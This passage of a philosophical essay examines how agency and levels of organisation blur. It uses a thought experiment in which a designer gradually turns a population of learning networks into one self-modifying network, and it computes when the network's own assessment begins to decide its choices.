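The boundary between an agentic level and a selecting level is also vague. The navigation program fails to change its route whenever its map is out of date, and there is no exact number of such failures at which it would stop being an agent.

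Agency is also relative to the period considered, because a system may respond to changed consequences over one period and not over another, as the wasp lineage did. If, as has been claimed, agency depends on a reference frame, it is relative to other choices too.

No known quantity measures agency in the way that the ratio of eigenvalues measures the separation of rates. The nearest candidate is the response to an intervention. The observers disagreed about whether the network with two levers was learning, but they agreed about how it responded. If people agree on the intervention, the behaviour to record and the period, they can test for a response, and the result isn't a matter of convention. They may still disagree about how large a response must be to count as agency.

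So agency is vague and relative, as levels are, but its boundary can fall in a different place. The thermostat with the ageing spring had a wide gap between timescales but was not clearly an agent. The two animals that learned to fight or yield were clearly agents, even though there was no such gap.

### From separate loops to one process

A series of small changes can separate these boundaries. Imagine 100 networks that adjust their weights while they work on a task, each with its own learning settings, such as a learning rate. Every 1,000 steps, an outside program ranks the networks by score, replaces the worst 20 with copies of the best, and slightly alters the copies' settings. A designer then moves gradually towards networks that modify themselves, by making three kinds of change:

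- **Speed.** The learning settings change faster, until they change as fast as the weights.
- **Copying.** The program replaces 19 networks per round, then 18, and finally none, while each network takes over the job of altering its own settings.
- **Judgement.** The program's score counts for less, and the network's own assessment counts for more, in deciding which changes to keep.

The designer can make these changes separately, and the four views of levels respond to different ones.

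| View | What changes gradually | What changes abruptly |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps between rates mark levels | The reduced model becomes less accurate as the settings speed up | The fast and slow modes may merge at a definite ratio, if the weights and settings affect each other |
| Units of selection mark levels | Selection among the networks weakens as the program replaces fewer of them | Selection among them ends with the last replacement |
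| Levels depend on the observer's measure | Each description becomes better or worse at predicting | The number of levels changes when the observer picks another period or basis |
| Rates form a continuum | The rates move closer together | Nothing, unless the observer ranks components by update frequency |

On the timescale view, copying alone makes no difference. If each network takes over the changes to its settings but still makes them slowly, one self-modifying network contains two levels. On the selection view, the program can replace networks at every step and still select among them, so speed alone doesn't matter.

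Those who hold that levels depend on the observer can describe the system as one process or two at any stage. Bourrat's demand for equal periods and Abel and colleagues' choice of a basis would affect which description they used, but they would not have to switch at any particular stage. On the continuum view, the levels were never sharply distinct. Ranking by update frequency would add an artificial jump when two frequencies became exactly equal, even if the dynamics hardly changed.

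None of the four views depends on judgement, which matters most for agency. Suppose the program's score puts option A ahead by one point and the network's assessment puts option B ahead by one point. If the assessment has weight $w$ and the score has weight $1-w$, A leads by $1-2w$. A system that always chooses the leading option switches from A to B when $w$ passes 0.5, even if $w$ increases in very small steps.

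Noise would smooth the switch. If the system keeps A with probability $1/(1+e^{-10(1-2w)})$, it keeps A 88% of the time at $w=0.4$, half the time at 0.5 and 12% of the time at 0.6. The same gradual change in the design can therefore change behaviour abruptly or gradually, depending on the noise.

An experimenter could find the switch by reversing each judgement in turn. In the version without noise, reversing the program's score changes the choice only when $w$ is below 0.5, and reversing the network's own assessment changes it only when $w$ is above 0.5. The speeds and the number of copies can stay the same throughout, so counting levels by any of the four methods would not reveal the point at which the network's assessment starts to determine the choice.
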